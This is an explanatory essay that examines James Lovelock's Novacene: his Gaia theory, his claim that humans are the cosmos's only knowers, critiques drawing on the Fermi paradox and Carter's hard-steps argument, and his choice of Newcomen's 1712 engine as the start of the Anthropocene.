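# James Lovelock on humans as the only knowers of the cosmos and on the Anthropocene

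## Lovelock's claim that the cosmos came to know itself through humans

James Lovelock (1919–2022) was a British scientist and inventor best known for the theory of Gaia, which treats life on Earth and its surroundings as one self-regulating system. In *Novacene*, Lovelock (2019) argued that humans are probably the only beings who understand the cosmos, and that the cosmos has come to know itself through them. He also thought they would soon lose that position. In his view, the Anthropocene, a common but informal name for the age in which humans change the whole planet, had prepared the way for intelligent machines that would understand far more. He called the age of those machines the Novacene.

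### From Mars to Gaia

Lovelock trained as a chemist and worked as an independent scientist from 1961. By then he had invented the electron capture detector, a small instrument that picks up minute traces of chemicals in the air. He used it to find chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerator gases that later turned out to damage the ozone layer. The journalist Bryan Appleyard recounts in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* that Lovelock detected them first over Ireland and then on a voyage towards the Antarctic.

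In the early 1960s Lovelock advised a NASA team in California that was planning to look for life on Mars. Most of the proposed experiments would have tested Martian soil for microbes or for the chemicals that life on Earth uses. Lovelock (1979), in *Gaia: A New Look at Life on Earth*, recalled asking how anyone could be sure that tests modelled on life here would detect Martian life. He and a colleague, Dian Hitchcock, devised a test that needed only the composition of a planet's air. Living things take raw materials from the air and release wastes into it, so an inhabited planet should have an atmosphere far from chemical equilibrium. Earth's air holds both methane and oxygen, which react with each other in sunlight. To keep the methane at its present level, something must add at least 1,000 million tons of it a year, and at least twice that weight of oxygen to replace what the reaction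 uses up. The air of Mars is mostly carbon dioxide and shows no such imbalance. Lovelock concluded that the planet was probably dead, a finding that the project's funders did not welcome.

This work led Lovelock to the idea of Gaia. He reasoned that if life keeps the air in such an unlikely state, it might also keep the planet's whole surface habitable. With the biologist Lynn Margulis, he defined Gaia as the Earth's living things, air, oceans and soil, together forming a feedback system "which seeks an optimal physical and chemical environment for life".

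The main threat such a system would have to offset is the Sun, which brightens as it ages. Fusion turns four hydrogen nuclei in the core into one helium nucleus. With fewer particles to hold it up, the core contracts, heats up and burns faster. Lovelock estimated that the Sun's output had risen 20 per cent in 3.5 billion years, and that this should have heated the Earth's surface to 50°C and sterilised it. He credited life with preventing this, above all the plants and ocean organisms that remove carbon dioxide from the air. But he expected the brightening Sun to overwhelm Gaia eventually. He told Powell (2019), in *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, that nothing will stop the warming of the Sun.

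Biologists objected to the word "seeks" in the definition, arguing that a planet cannot plan and that natural selection works on organisms, not planets. In 1983 Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson answered with Daisyworld, a computer model of a planet with two kinds of plant and a sun that slowly grows hotter. Black daisies absorb light and warm the ground, so they spread while the planet is cold. As the heat rises, white daisies take over and cool the planet by reflecting light. The temperature stays comfortable through a large change in sunlight, and as Lovelock stressed in *The Earth as a Living Organism* (1988), the daisies need no foresight for this. The model shows that regulation without planning is possible, but not that the Earth works this way, since Lovelock and Watson chose plants whose effect on the climate happens to suit the plants.

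Scientists now widely accept that living things shape the air and the climate, but Watson himself came to doubt that a living planet regulates itself as a matter of course. According to a reviewer in the London Review of Books, he suggested instead that complex life would never have evolved here if the climate had not stayed stable, so anyone who looks back will find a stable past. This is slightly awkward for *Novacene*, because Watson's explanation fits Lovelock's claim that humans are alone better than Lovelock's own does. If life tends to keep its planet habitable, as Lovelock believed, then other planets with life should also stay mild long enough for understanding to evolve. Humans are more likely to be alone if the Earth was merely lucky.

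### How *Novacene* came to be written

Lovelock gave Powell two reasons for writing the book: he needed the income, and he could not help wondering where the idea of a self-regulating planet would lead. He wrote about 55,000 words that, by Appleyard's account, baffled the publisher. Appleyard then spent three months shortening, clarifying and organising the text, and added some poetry. The copyright page of the Czech translation, Lovelock and Appleyard (2022), *Novacén*, lists both men as rights holders. It is therefore unwise to rest much on the exact wording of *Novacene*, which may be Appleyard's. The main ideas can safely be attributed to Lovelock, because he repeated them in interviews.

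The finished book, *Novacene*, has 23 short chapters in three parts. "The Knowing Cosmos" is about humans as the beings who understand. "The Age of Fire" covers the Anthropocene, which Lovelock dated from Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, and "Into the Novacene" is about the machines. The book has no citations, which the London Review of Books reviewer found maddening, especially because Lovelock was not always reliable on facts. He had earlier backed a false story that a ban on the insecticide DDT caused a huge rise in malaria deaths.

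### "We Are Alone"

The opening chapter gives the age of the cosmos as 13.8 billion years, the Earth as 4.5 billion, life on it as 3.7 billion, and *Homo sapiens* as a little over 300,000. Copernicus, Kepler, Galileo and Newton all belong to the last five hundred years, which is about one part in 28 million of the age of the cosmos. In Lovelock's account, the cosmos therefore knew nothing of itself for almost all of its existence. He dates its awakening from the time when humans had both the instruments and the ideas to observe the night sky and analyse what they saw.

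Lovelock thinks the same thing has happened nowhere else and calls our existence "a freakish one-off." He argues that evolution took nearly a third of the age of the cosmos to produce one organism capable of understanding. Many people find it hard to believe that there is no other intelligent life when there may be two trillion galaxies with a hundred billion stars in each, but he thinks they are misled by the big numbers.

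The chapter then turns to the ageing Earth. Lovelock points out that on a hot day a slate roof can be 40 degrees hotter than a nearby conifer, because the tree cools itself by evaporating water. Gaia does such cooling for the whole planet, but it is old, and a shock it would once have survived could now break it. He ends by saying he is fairly sure that beings able to understand the cosmos evolved only on Earth, and just as sure that their existence is in danger. In any case, he says, their reign as "sole understanders of the cosmos" is nearly over.

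Appleyard explains in the preface that Lovelock preferred "cosmos" to "universe" because by cosmos he meant everything we can see or know, while the universe might be something larger that we can know nothing about. His claim that we are alone in the cosmos is therefore more modest than it sounds, since beings that no telescope could detect would not contradict it.

Lovelock used "understander" and "knower" for a being that can observe the cosmos and reason about what it is. A dog that looks at the Moon is not a knower in this sense, because feeling and perceiving are not enough. Lovelock was less clear about when humans became knowers. His figure of 3.7 billion years is the time evolution took to produce a species with the capacity, whereas his picture of an awakening in the last few centuries depends on what some members of that species did with it. When that awakening began is open to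 argument, since Greek astronomers were measuring the Earth and cataloguing stars well before the Christian era. The distinction between having the capacity and using it matters for the claim that humans are alone, because a clever species on another planet might never take up astronomy and so, in Lovelock's terms, would leave the cosmos asleep.

Lovelock used "cyborg", the most confusing of his terms, to mean a wholly electronic being that designs and builds itself, whereas most people take it to mean a mixture of flesh and machine. In a passage of the book that Fisk (2019) reprinted in *James Lovelock at 100*, he traced the word to Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, who coined it in 1960, and defined it as an organism as self-sufficient as a human being but built from engineered materials. Clynes and Kline meant a human being adapted by engineers for life in space, so the everyday sense is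 closer to theirs than Lovelock's is. Lovelock kept the word to stress that these electronic beings, like humans, would come out of Darwinian evolution.

The phrase about the cosmos knowing itself can be read in two ways. On the modest reading, humans are part of the cosmos and know something about the rest of it, so the cosmos now contains some knowledge of itself. This is true, and it would still be true if a thousand other species had the same knowledge. On the bolder reading, the cosmos as a whole has begun to be aware, as a whole person is aware and not just the person's eyes. Nothing in the chapter supports this. A person's eyes send signals to a brain, which uses them to steer the whole body, but what astronomers learn about a distant galaxy has no effect on the galaxy.

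### Earlier versions of the idea

Others had used almost the same words long before. The biologist Julian Huxley opened his essay *Transhumanism*, first published in 1957, by saying that after a thousand million years of evolution "the universe is becoming conscious of itself". He placed this awareness in "a few of us human beings", and added that it had perhaps also arisen on the planets of other stars. Humans, he argued, now decide the future course of evolution on Earth whether they want to or not, as if someone had made them managing director of the business without asking. He thought their awareness and this role gave them a duty to explore and develop what human nature can become. He called this belief transhumanism, and said that man would remain man while transcending himself.

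The best-known version comes from the American television series *Cosmos* (1980), written by Sagan, Soter and Druyan. In the first episode, the astronomer Carl Sagan told viewers, "We are a way for the cosmos to know itself." A little later he said that the Milky Way may hold many worlds where matter has grown to consciousness. He repeated the line in the last episode, *Who Speaks for Earth?* (1980), where he described humans as "the local eyes and ears and thoughts and feelings of the cosmos". Sagan meant, as "a way" and "local" indicate, that humans are one means by which the cosmos knows itself, and he hoped there were others.

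Lovelock had published his own version a year before Sagan's, about the Earth rather than the cosmos. In the last part of *Gaia* he suggested that humanity was already beginning to serve as the planet's nervous system and brain. "She is now through us awake and aware of herself," he wrote of Gaia, who he said had seen her own face through the eyes of astronauts. The bolder reading has some support here. Lovelock imagined astronomers giving a few weeks' warning of an asteroid about a mile wide, and rockets with hydrogen bombs pushing it off course. Knowledge gathered by one part of the system would then protect the whole, roughly as an animal's nervous system does. The cosmos has no such arrangement, so the idea became only a figure of speech when Lovelock later applied it to the cosmos.

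In 1979 he was also much less sure that humans were special. He wrote that they were perhaps not the first species to fill the role, nor possibly the last, and proposed the sperm whale, with its enormous brain, as another candidate. By 2016 his emphasis had changed, and *Leading environmentalist James Lovelock* (Johnston, 2016) reported his view that humans should save themselves and not the planet. He reasoned that some physicists suspect information is the basis of the cosmos, and if they are right, "then our survival is crucial".

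*Novacene* has no references, so readers can't tell from the book whether Lovelock took the idea from Huxley or Sagan. He certainly knew of Sagan, who as editor of the journal *Icarus* had accepted Lovelock's early work on planetary atmospheres after other journals rejected it. Sagan had spoken of "a way", but Lovelock wrote that only humans are "the way in which the cosmos has awoken to self-knowledge". Huxley wanted better humans and Sagan wanted humans to survive, while Lovelock cheerfully expected a successor to take over the work of knowing from humans entirely. In the preface, Appleyard accepts the possibility that life and knowledge will become wholly electronic.

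The two additions are connected. John Gribbin, Lovelock's friend and biographer, thinks the book rests on the conviction that Earth is probably the only home of intelligent life, at least in this galaxy. The end of understanding on Earth would be a local misfortune if other beings already understand the cosmos. If there are none, the cosmos would again contain nothing that understands it, so it becomes urgent that somebody or something should carry on.

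1. We are alone. As far as anyone can see, evolution has produced beings that understand the cosmos only once, on Earth.
2. The Anthropocene, which began with Newcomen's engine in 1712, gave those beings power over the whole planet and vastly more knowledge than they had before.
3. The knowing now passes to machines. Out of the artificial intelligence that humans have built will come cyborgs, which will understand the cosmos better than humans can.

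## The argument that no one else understands the cosmos

Lovelock argued that humans are the only knowers of the cosmos because evolution took so long to produce them and because nobody has seen a trace of any others.

When Powell asked why he disagreed with most astrobiologists, Lovelock began his answer with "Time." He could not believe that a process as slow as the one that produced a knower on Earth had succeeded twice. The first stars had to burn out and scatter their elements before planets like the Earth could form. Life here then took 3.7 billion years, or 27 per cent of the age of the cosmos, to produce a knower. In about another billion years the brightening Sun will overwhelm life, so a further delay of that length would have left no one here to understand the cosmos.

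The argument from silence appears in Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract adapted from *Novacene*. It starts with the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where the aliens were. The galaxy is so old that aliens with spaceships should have crossed it by now, and their absence is the Fermi paradox. Lovelock added that an earlier species like ours would have gone on to build artificial intelligence, which might by now dominate the universe. Astronomers would easily detect it, he argued, because "It would be everywhere." They have found nothing, so he concluded that there was no such species.

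Lovelock stated this conclusion more firmly in some places than in others. The book calls human existence a "freakish one-off", and the extract states outright that we are alone and that our machine successors will be too. He told Powell only that the chances of intelligent life elsewhere are "very poor", which is much easier to defend.

### Many planets at once

Life can develop on many planets at once, and a slow start on one takes no time away from the others. The time argument would be a good argument if there were only one planet. With many, the chance that knowers arise somewhere depends on the number of suitable planets, M, and the chance, p, that a given one produces knowers before it becomes uninhabitable. The chance that a given planet fails is 1 − p, so the chance that all M fail is (1 − p)^M, which is very close to e^(−Mp).

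Lovelock's figures for galaxies and stars give 2 × 10^23 stars. If one star in 2,000 has a suitable planet, the number of such planets, M, is 10^20. Let p be the chance that any one of them has knowers. If p is 10^−18, we should expect about 100 other planets with knowers, and the chance that there are none is about 4 × 10^−44. If p is 10^−20, we should expect one, and the chance of being alone is 37 per cent. If p is 10^−22, it is 99 per cent. Lowering p by a factor of ten thousand therefore raises the chance of being alone from almost zero to 99 per cent. Nobody knows p to anything like that precision, and we cannot work it out from the 3.7 billion years that evolution took on Earth.

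Planets also formed earlier in the history of the cosmos than Lovelock supposed. The astronomer David Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, points to Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old with five planets smaller than the Earth. Rocky planets therefore existed when the cosmos was about 2.8 billion years old. If one of them had taken 4.5 billion years to produce a technological species, as the Earth did, that species would have appeared about 6.5 billion years ago, before the Sun formed.

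The figure of 27 per cent is also a share of the wrong total, the age of the cosmos, because the Sun sets the deadline for evolution on Earth. Life may have 4.7 billion years here in all (3.7 so far and one to come), and it took 79 per cent of that time to produce a knower. That share is more striking, and a much better argument starts from it.

### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter published that argument in 1983. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) set out his reasoning and then dispute it in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Carter noticed that humans arrived about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. He thought this odd, because the speed of evolution and the lifetime of a star have nothing directly to do with each other, and he considered three explanations. If intelligence typically evolves much faster than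 stars age, we should have appeared on a much younger Earth. If the two times are typically about equal, that is an unexplained coincidence. If intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, almost no planet produces it, and the rare ones that do take a substantial fraction of the time available. Carter chose the last explanation and inferred that beings like us are very rare.

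He explained the rarity by hard steps, which are evolutionary events so unlikely that each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If a step takes an average time τ and the planet stays habitable for a much shorter time T, the chance that the step happens in time is about T/τ. If n such steps must happen in order, the chance that they all happen in time grows as T^n, so a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 2^n times the chance.

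Planets that succeed complete the last step, on average, after a fraction n/(n + 1) of their habitable time, which leaves 1/(n + 1). Dividing the first fraction by the second gives n, so n is roughly the time elapsed divided by the habitable time left.

But estimates of the time left vary a good deal. As the Sun warms the Earth, rocks weather faster and draw carbon dioxide out of the air, until plants have too little to grow. In an early estimate, from 1982, Lovelock and Michael Whitfield gave land plants only another 100 million years. Most later models put the figure between half a billion and 1.3 billion. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) uses recent evidence that weathering responds only weakly to temperature. In many of its model runs, carbon dioxide falls more slowly and plants survive until the heat kills them, at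 about 65°C, as much as 1.86 billion years from now.

| Habitable time left (billion years) | Source of the estimate | n, with 3.7 billion years elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lovelock and Whitfield, 1982 | 37 |
| 0.5 | Low end of later models | 7.4 |
| 1 | Common earlier estimate | 3.7 |
| 1.86 | Longest estimate by Graham and colleagues | 2.0 |

Graham and colleagues count from an earlier date, when water first flowed 4.4 billion years ago, which gives 2.4 with their longest estimate. Carter allowed the Earth another five billion years and proposed only one or two steps. All these values rest on a single case. Even if there was just one hard step, a successful planet has a 21 per cent chance of completing it 79 per cent or more of the way through its habitable time, so our lateness is weak evidence for any particular n.

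It is no evidence for p. Suppose knowers need one hard step and planets stay habitable for five billion years. If the step takes a trillion years on average, knowers appear on one planet in 200, which is an enormous number of planets out of 10^20. If it takes 10^30 years, the expected number of planets with knowers is a half, and most likely there are none. In both cases, any knowers who exist will have appeared, on average, halfway through their planet's habitable time. They would see the same history when they looked back, because planets without knowers have nobody to record theirs. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can find themselves only where observers were able to arise. Graham and colleagues accept this. They think their longer estimate makes intelligence look somewhat less difficult, but add that it could be extremely rare even with a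 single hard step.

### Did the Earth have to get ready?

Carter ruled out fast evolution because, he wrote, "it is hard to think of any particular reason" for our late arrival. Mills and colleagues, who are Earth scientists and astronomers, think there is an obvious reason, which is that the Earth could not have supported us for most of its history.

Their main example is oxygen. The air held almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, roughly halfway through the Earth's history, so complex cells and animals probably could not have evolved before then. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. On this view, humans appeared soon after the planet was ready for them, so improbable steps are not needed to explain why they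 appeared so late.

Supporters of hard steps usually reply that some events, such as the origin of complex cells, seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues answer that we may have lost the evidence of the others. Plants descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium over a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as unique, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than half a million species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably never have known about it. The first success may also prevent later ones by taking all the available room. The same may be true of knowers, since modern humans may have helped to drive the Neanderthals extinct.

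Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter, and oxygen does not explain the timing of two of their five candidate steps. Life began, and photosynthesis began to release oxygen, when the air had none. For these steps they suggest other conditions, such as the end of heavy meteorite impacts or cooler seas, but the evidence is weaker. If the rise of oxygen was itself a fluke, there were still hard steps, but they were geological. The closest thing to a reply, *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), discusses their critique but treats the genetic code and symbolic language as the bottlenecks. These are close to the two steps Carter first proposed, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

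The timing of life's origin might help settle one of these cases. Hard steps should be spread fairly evenly, so if there were two, the first should have come nearly two billion years after the Earth became habitable. Life appeared within 800 million years, and possibly within 36 million. Graham and colleagues calculate that a gap of less than about 79 million years would be tentative evidence that the origin of life was not a hard step.

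Lovelock is in an odd position because the rival to Carter's theory is much closer to his own theory, Gaia. A planet that life gradually makes fit for more complicated life is very nearly Gaia. If Gaia works everywhere, T is longer on every living planet. With four hard steps, doubling T makes success 16 times as likely.

M grows as well. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene* recounts his complaint that planet hunters forget how much life changes its surroundings, and that by their methods a distant observer would place the Earth outside the habitable zone. So there should be more places where knowers could arise than astronomers usually count. Lovelock could reply that Gaia can do nothing for a planet until life has started. He believed the Sun is already too hot for life to begin again here, which suggests that life can begin only during a short early period. But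 he would then have to place most of the improbability in the origin of life, or in the last step from clever animal to knower, and the time argument does neither.

### Why is the sky so quiet?

The silence argument is stronger because it uses evidence from beyond the Earth. The astrophysicist Michael Hart in 1975 and the physicist Frank Tipler in 1980 turned Fermi's question into a formal argument. Even slow ships could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old. Tipler considered self-copying probes, which would land, build copies of themselves from local materials and send them on. A single launch long ago should have been enough to fill the galaxy. Since the probes are not here, Tipler concluded that nobody had launched any and that no other advanced civilisation had arisen.

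Lovelock's version is essentially Tipler's with smarter probes, which helps his case a little. One common explanation for the silence is that settlers would choose the most pleasant worlds and leave large gaps, but machines that need only energy and raw materials would have more places to settle.

Kipping extends the calculation from the galaxy to the universe. In his model, each galaxy has a small, constant chance of launching something that spreads outwards as a sphere while the universe expands. If launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and the spread moves at a tenth of the speed of light, about one galaxy in a million must have had a launch for half the universe to be full by now. Near the speed of light, one in a billion is enough. So "everywhere" is only a slight exaggeration, provided that somebody launched such machines at all.

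Critics have mostly disputed that condition or the speed of the spread. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 that expansion would be more like a slow diffusion, that visitors might have left us alone on purpose, and that some civilisations might build machines to hunt the probes. Others have shown that settlement can leave large empty regions, and we may live in one. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that no civilisation may be able to keep up exponential growth, in which case the lack of visitors here does not prove that no other civilisations exist. The weakness of most of these proposals is that they must hold for nearly every civilisation, because one exception could fill the galaxy.

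A more damaging problem for Lovelock is that he needs to rule out other knowers, but the silence rules out only machines that spread. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) separates the two by giving planets different stages for intelligent life and for a "Space Age" in which life can both send and detect signals between stars. Suppose that only a fraction q of knowers ever release machines that fill space. The silence then limits Mpq, the expected number of releases, but not Mp, the expected number of knowing species. If q were one in a million, the sky would probably still be quiet even with hundreds of thousands of other knowing species.

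Lovelock's own forecast gives some reason to think q is small. He expected our cyborgs to depend at first on the Earth's living things to keep the planet cool. When Powell asked whether they would find a way to survive the Sun's final heating, Lovelock said they might not worry about it, because they would think so fast that it would seem unbelievably distant. He did not say they would leave. If our machines may stay on Earth until the Sun destroys them, the machines of other civilizations may also stay on their home planets until their own suns destroy them.

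The selection effect applies here too, because filled regions might no longer produce beings like us. We would then find ourselves in an unfilled region whether unfilled regions were common or extremely rare. Kipping grants that we could then learn very little from our existence alone. A different rule, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to theories on which more observers exist. In his model it favours a universe about 63 per cent full, which would contain plenty of other civilisations. There is no agreement about which rule is right. Looking at the sky is of limited help in detecting the fastest spread, since a front moving at almost the speed of light would arrive soon after the first light that could reveal it.

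### Putting numbers on our ignorance

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) supports Lovelock better than either of his own arguments does. It starts from the Drake equation, which estimates the number N of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. The equation multiplies the rate of star formation by the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per such star, the fractions of these that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and finally the number of years such civilisations last. People usually use a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this implies a certainty nobody has, and that the false certainty creates the paradox.

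They show the effect with an invented example. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at each star, and each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. With the middle value of 0.1 for each, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10^−44. But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time. The average is still 100 because some draws give very crowded galaxies, which offset the many draws in which a few low factors leave no civilisations.

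For the real equation they gave each factor a range that reflects present knowledge. The range for the origin of life was by far the widest, because the rate could be wrong by tens of orders of magnitude in either direction. The average for N was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. Before accounting for the silence, they put the chance that we are alone at 52 per cent for the galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe. Accounting for it raised the chance to between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe. The low figures come from radio searches of nearby stars, which have covered so little that they hardly change the estimates. Mills and colleagues likewise report that most people who search for signals are not puzzled by the lack of them. The high figures assume that civilisations would have spread through the galaxy, so the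 doubts about Hart and Tipler apply to them too.

This calculation supports Lovelock's objection that a huge number of stars does not make other civilisations likely, since the chance at each star may be unimaginably small. But it does not justify the phrase "freakish one-off". Even on the strongest reading of the silence, there is a 15 per cent chance that another civilisation exists somewhere in the observable universe. Lovelock also claimed that humans are the first, as well as the only, beings to understand the cosmos, but N counts only civilisations that exist at the same time. A species that understood the cosmos for ten thousand years and then died out would contradict him without adding to N today.

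Scientists who study the question lean the other way, though not heavily. Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues polled researchers between February and June 2024 and published the results in *Nature Astronomy* in 2025 as *Surveys of the Scientific Community on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Life*. *Do aliens exist?*, an account for general readers by Vickers, Taylor and McMahon, gives 1,055 respondents, of whom 521 were astrobiologists, and reports that 86.6 per cent thought at least basic life probably exists beyond the Earth. According to Fast Feed's *Does Extraterrestrial Life Exist?*, agreement fell to 67.4 per cent for complex life and 58.2 per cent for intelligent life. Lovelock's view is therefore in the minority but not eccentric. The respondents had no observations of alien life to go on, so they were mostly judging how far to trust the big numbers, and people who expect to find alien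 life are more likely to become astrobiologists.

Discovering a second origin of life would be stronger evidence than any poll of scientists, because it would remove most of the uncertainty that makes it plausible, in the calculation by Sandberg and colleagues, that we are alone. In 2025 astronomers reported possible signs of life in the atmosphere of the planet K2-18b, but fewer than 7 per cent of astrobiologists believed the claim in a poll of nearly 500 scientists, according to *Does a distant alien world harbor promising signs of life?* (2026).

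## Why Lovelock starts the Anthropocene in 1712

Lovelock started the Anthropocene in 1712, when Thomas Newcomen, a blacksmith and lay preacher from Dartmouth in Devon, built a pump at a coal mine near Dudley Castle in the English Midlands. Lovelock thought this pump gave humans, whom he considered the only knowers of the cosmos, their power over the Earth. Most scientists who use the word Anthropocene prefer another date, but Lovelock based his choice on energy rather than evidence in rocks.

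### Newcomen's engine

A piston moved up and down in a vertical cylinder above a boiler. It hung by a chain from one end of a heavy beam, which rocked like a seesaw, and the pump rods hung from the other end, down the mine shaft. *Thermodynamic Modeling of a Newcomen Steam Engine* (2012) describes the main parts of the cycle, which ran as follows:

1. The weight of the pump rods pulled their end of the beam down and the piston up, while steam from the boiler filled the cylinder below the piston.
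2. A valve shut off the steam, and a jet of cold water sprayed into the cylinder. The steam condensed into a little water and left a partial vacuum.
3. The air outside pressed on the top of the piston and drove it down.
4. The piston pulled the beam down with it, and the other end of the beam rose and lifted the water. Then the steam valve opened again.

Atmospheric pressure pushed the piston, and the steam only created the vacuum. This suited the metalworkers of the time, who could not yet make cylinders strong enough for high-pressure steam.

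World History Encyclopedia's *The Steam Engine in the British Industrial Revolution* says the Dudley engine raised 5,000 gallons an hour from a shaft 153 feet deep. That takes about 2.9 kilowatts, roughly the power of an electric kettle. Lovelock put the engine's power at 4 kilowatts.

Newcomen's engine burned a great deal of coal, because each spray of cold water also chilled the cylinder, and the next steam had to reheat it. James Watt later avoided this by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. According to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018), the engineer John Smeaton measured how much coal each design needed per horsepower-hour. Watt's needed 8.8 pounds, half as much as the best Newcomen engine Smeaton had built. That Newcomen engine therefore needed 17.6 pounds and turned only about 1 per cent of the coal's heat into useful work.

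This hardly mattered at a coal mine, where fuel was cheap, and about half of all Newcomen engines stood at coal mines, according to EBSCO's *Steam Engine is Developed*. Their use there led to the feedback that interested Lovelock. Flooding had kept miners out of the deeper seams. The engines drained those seams, the miners brought up more coal, and some of that coal ran more engines. Later engines carried coal to the ships by rail and powered mills and trains, which burned still more of it.

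*Novacene* stresses that the engine spread because it was profitable. Tin mine owners in Cornwall had to bring in their coal by sea, and their fuel bills made them good customers for Watt, whose firm charged them a third of what they saved on coal. By the mid-1830s, small improvements had cut the Watt engine's coal consumption to 3.5 pounds per horsepower-hour.

### Accelerated evolution

Lovelock defended the date most fully in *A Rough Ride to the Future* (2014). He proposed that the Anthropocene began when people first made a source of energy that others could copy and that was powerful enough to do what would otherwise have been practically impossible. Teams of horses could have drained the mine, but not cheaply, day and night, for days on end. He insisted that he did not simply mean the start of industry, because the Romans already had industry.

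He also suggested a physical threshold. As you slowly open a kitchen tap, the smooth stream suddenly becomes turbulent once the flow passes a critical rate. Lovelock thought that life and rapid invention might each have begun in a similar way, when a steady flow of energy reached about one kilowatt per square metre. This is roughly the strength of strong sunlight, and in his view Newcomen's engine was the first machine to use an artificial source of that intensity for days at a time. But an ordinary wood fire easily exceeds it, and people had kept fires going for hundreds of thousands of years. Lovelock also had no way to calculate when invention would take off, as engineers can for turbulence in a pipe. He also wrote that coal gives ten times as much energy as the same weight of wood, but it gives only about twice as much as dry wood.

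Lovelock thought a new kind of evolution followed the engine, about a million times faster than Darwin's. People can pick out the best machine and make more of it at once, while natural selection has to wait for useful mutations to appear by chance and for the organisms that carry them to leave more offspring. His most striking example is the computer chip, whose components doubled in number about every two years for nearly fifty years. He said the total improvement was a thousand trillion times, but 25 doublings come to about 34 million. That is still extremely fast, and he was probably right that no large animal has ever changed at anything like that rate. But "a million times faster" has no exact meaning unless we can measure changes in a chip and a wing on the same scale.

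It is also doubtful that the acceleration began with Newcomen. Dutch spectacle makers were selling the first telescopes in 1608, and Newton built a reflecting telescope sixty years later, about as long as engineers took to get from Smeaton's best Newcomen engine to the efficient engines of the 1830s. Lovelock argued that the curve of the annual rate of invention, traced backwards, flattens out in the eighteenth century. But any steady exponential curve looks flat far enough back, and where it seems to flatten depends on the scale of the graph. He needed to show that the percentage growth rate changed around 1712, and he gave no figures for that.

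### The second use of sunlight

*Novacene* has a simpler scheme, which Meehan Crist sets out in the London Review of Books. First, photosynthesis turned sunlight into chemical energy. Then, from 1712, engines turned the ancient sunlight stored in coal into work. In the coming age, machines will turn sunlight into information. (Why information should matter so much to the cosmos belongs to Lovelock's account of the machines.)

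One objection to the 1712 date is that windmills and watermills had already been turning sunlight into work for centuries. The Sun's heat drives the wind and evaporates the water that falls as rain and runs down to the mill. Lovelock himself called wind and water power "second-hand sunlight". One reply is that mills could use only the energy the Sun was supplying at the time. Perkins (2017), in *Changing Energy*, observes that farming societies all lived on the yearly input of solar energy, whereas coal gave people a store that had built up over millions of years.

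The science writer Matt Ridley gives a better reply in *James Lovelock recants his alarmism*. Before Newcomen, people got heat from wood and motion from wind or oxen, but they could not turn one into the other, except for an instant in the barrel of a gun. Newcomen's engine made heat do continuous work, and nearly all the world's work now starts as heat. Ridley thinks Lovelock missed this point. It is a much clearer reason to call the engine new than the threshold of one kilowatt. Even so, 1712 is not quite the "clear and unequivocal date" Lovelock called it, because Thomas Savery had patented a steam pump without a piston in 1698. Savery's pump was of little use in deep mines, so Newcomen's was the first practical one.

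### Earlier and later starting dates

The ecologist Eugene Stoermer had been using the word Anthropocene since the 1980s. The chemist Paul Crutzen made it famous in 2000, when he and Stoermer proposed that the new age began in the late eighteenth century because air bubbles in polar ice show carbon dioxide and methane starting to rise then. They noted that Watt's steam engine dates from the same period, and Stories of Change describes how Crutzen tied the start to Watt in 2002. Lovelock preferred the original engine of 1712 to Watt's improved one, which is reasonable if the question is who began the process.

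The climate scientist William Ruddiman argued in 2003 that the Anthropocene began far earlier. Carbon dioxide should have gone on falling after the last ice age, as it had in earlier warm periods, but about 8,000 years ago it began to rise. Methane did the same about 5,000 years ago. Ruddiman attributed both rises to early farmers, who cleared forests and flooded fields to grow rice. Other scientists think slow changes in the oceans can account for much of the rise in carbon dioxide.

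Lewis and Maslin, in *The Human Planet*, reject the usual industrial date because it does not fit the scientific definition of an epoch. In 2015 they had suggested 1610, the date of a dip in carbon dioxide of 7 to 10 parts per million in an Antarctic ice core. After Europeans reached the Americas, disease, war and slavery killed about 50 million people there. Lewis and Maslin argued that forests then grew back over the abandoned farmland and removed carbon dioxide from the air. Data from another core, published by Amy King and colleagues in 2024, show a slower decline, so the dip may not be sharp enough to serve as a marker.

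The date that came closest to official approval was 1952. A working group of geologists proposed it because hydrogen bomb tests had begun to scatter plutonium over the whole planet, and they chose the yearly layers of mud in Crawford Lake, Canada, to define it. In March 2024 the responsible subcommission rejected the proposal by 12 votes to 4. Some members objected that a start in the 1950s would leave out farming and the Industrial Revolution. The working group's leaders complained about how the vote was run, but the International Union of Geological Sciences let it stand. The Anthropocene therefore remains an informal term, and officially we still live in the Holocene, which began 11,700 years ago.

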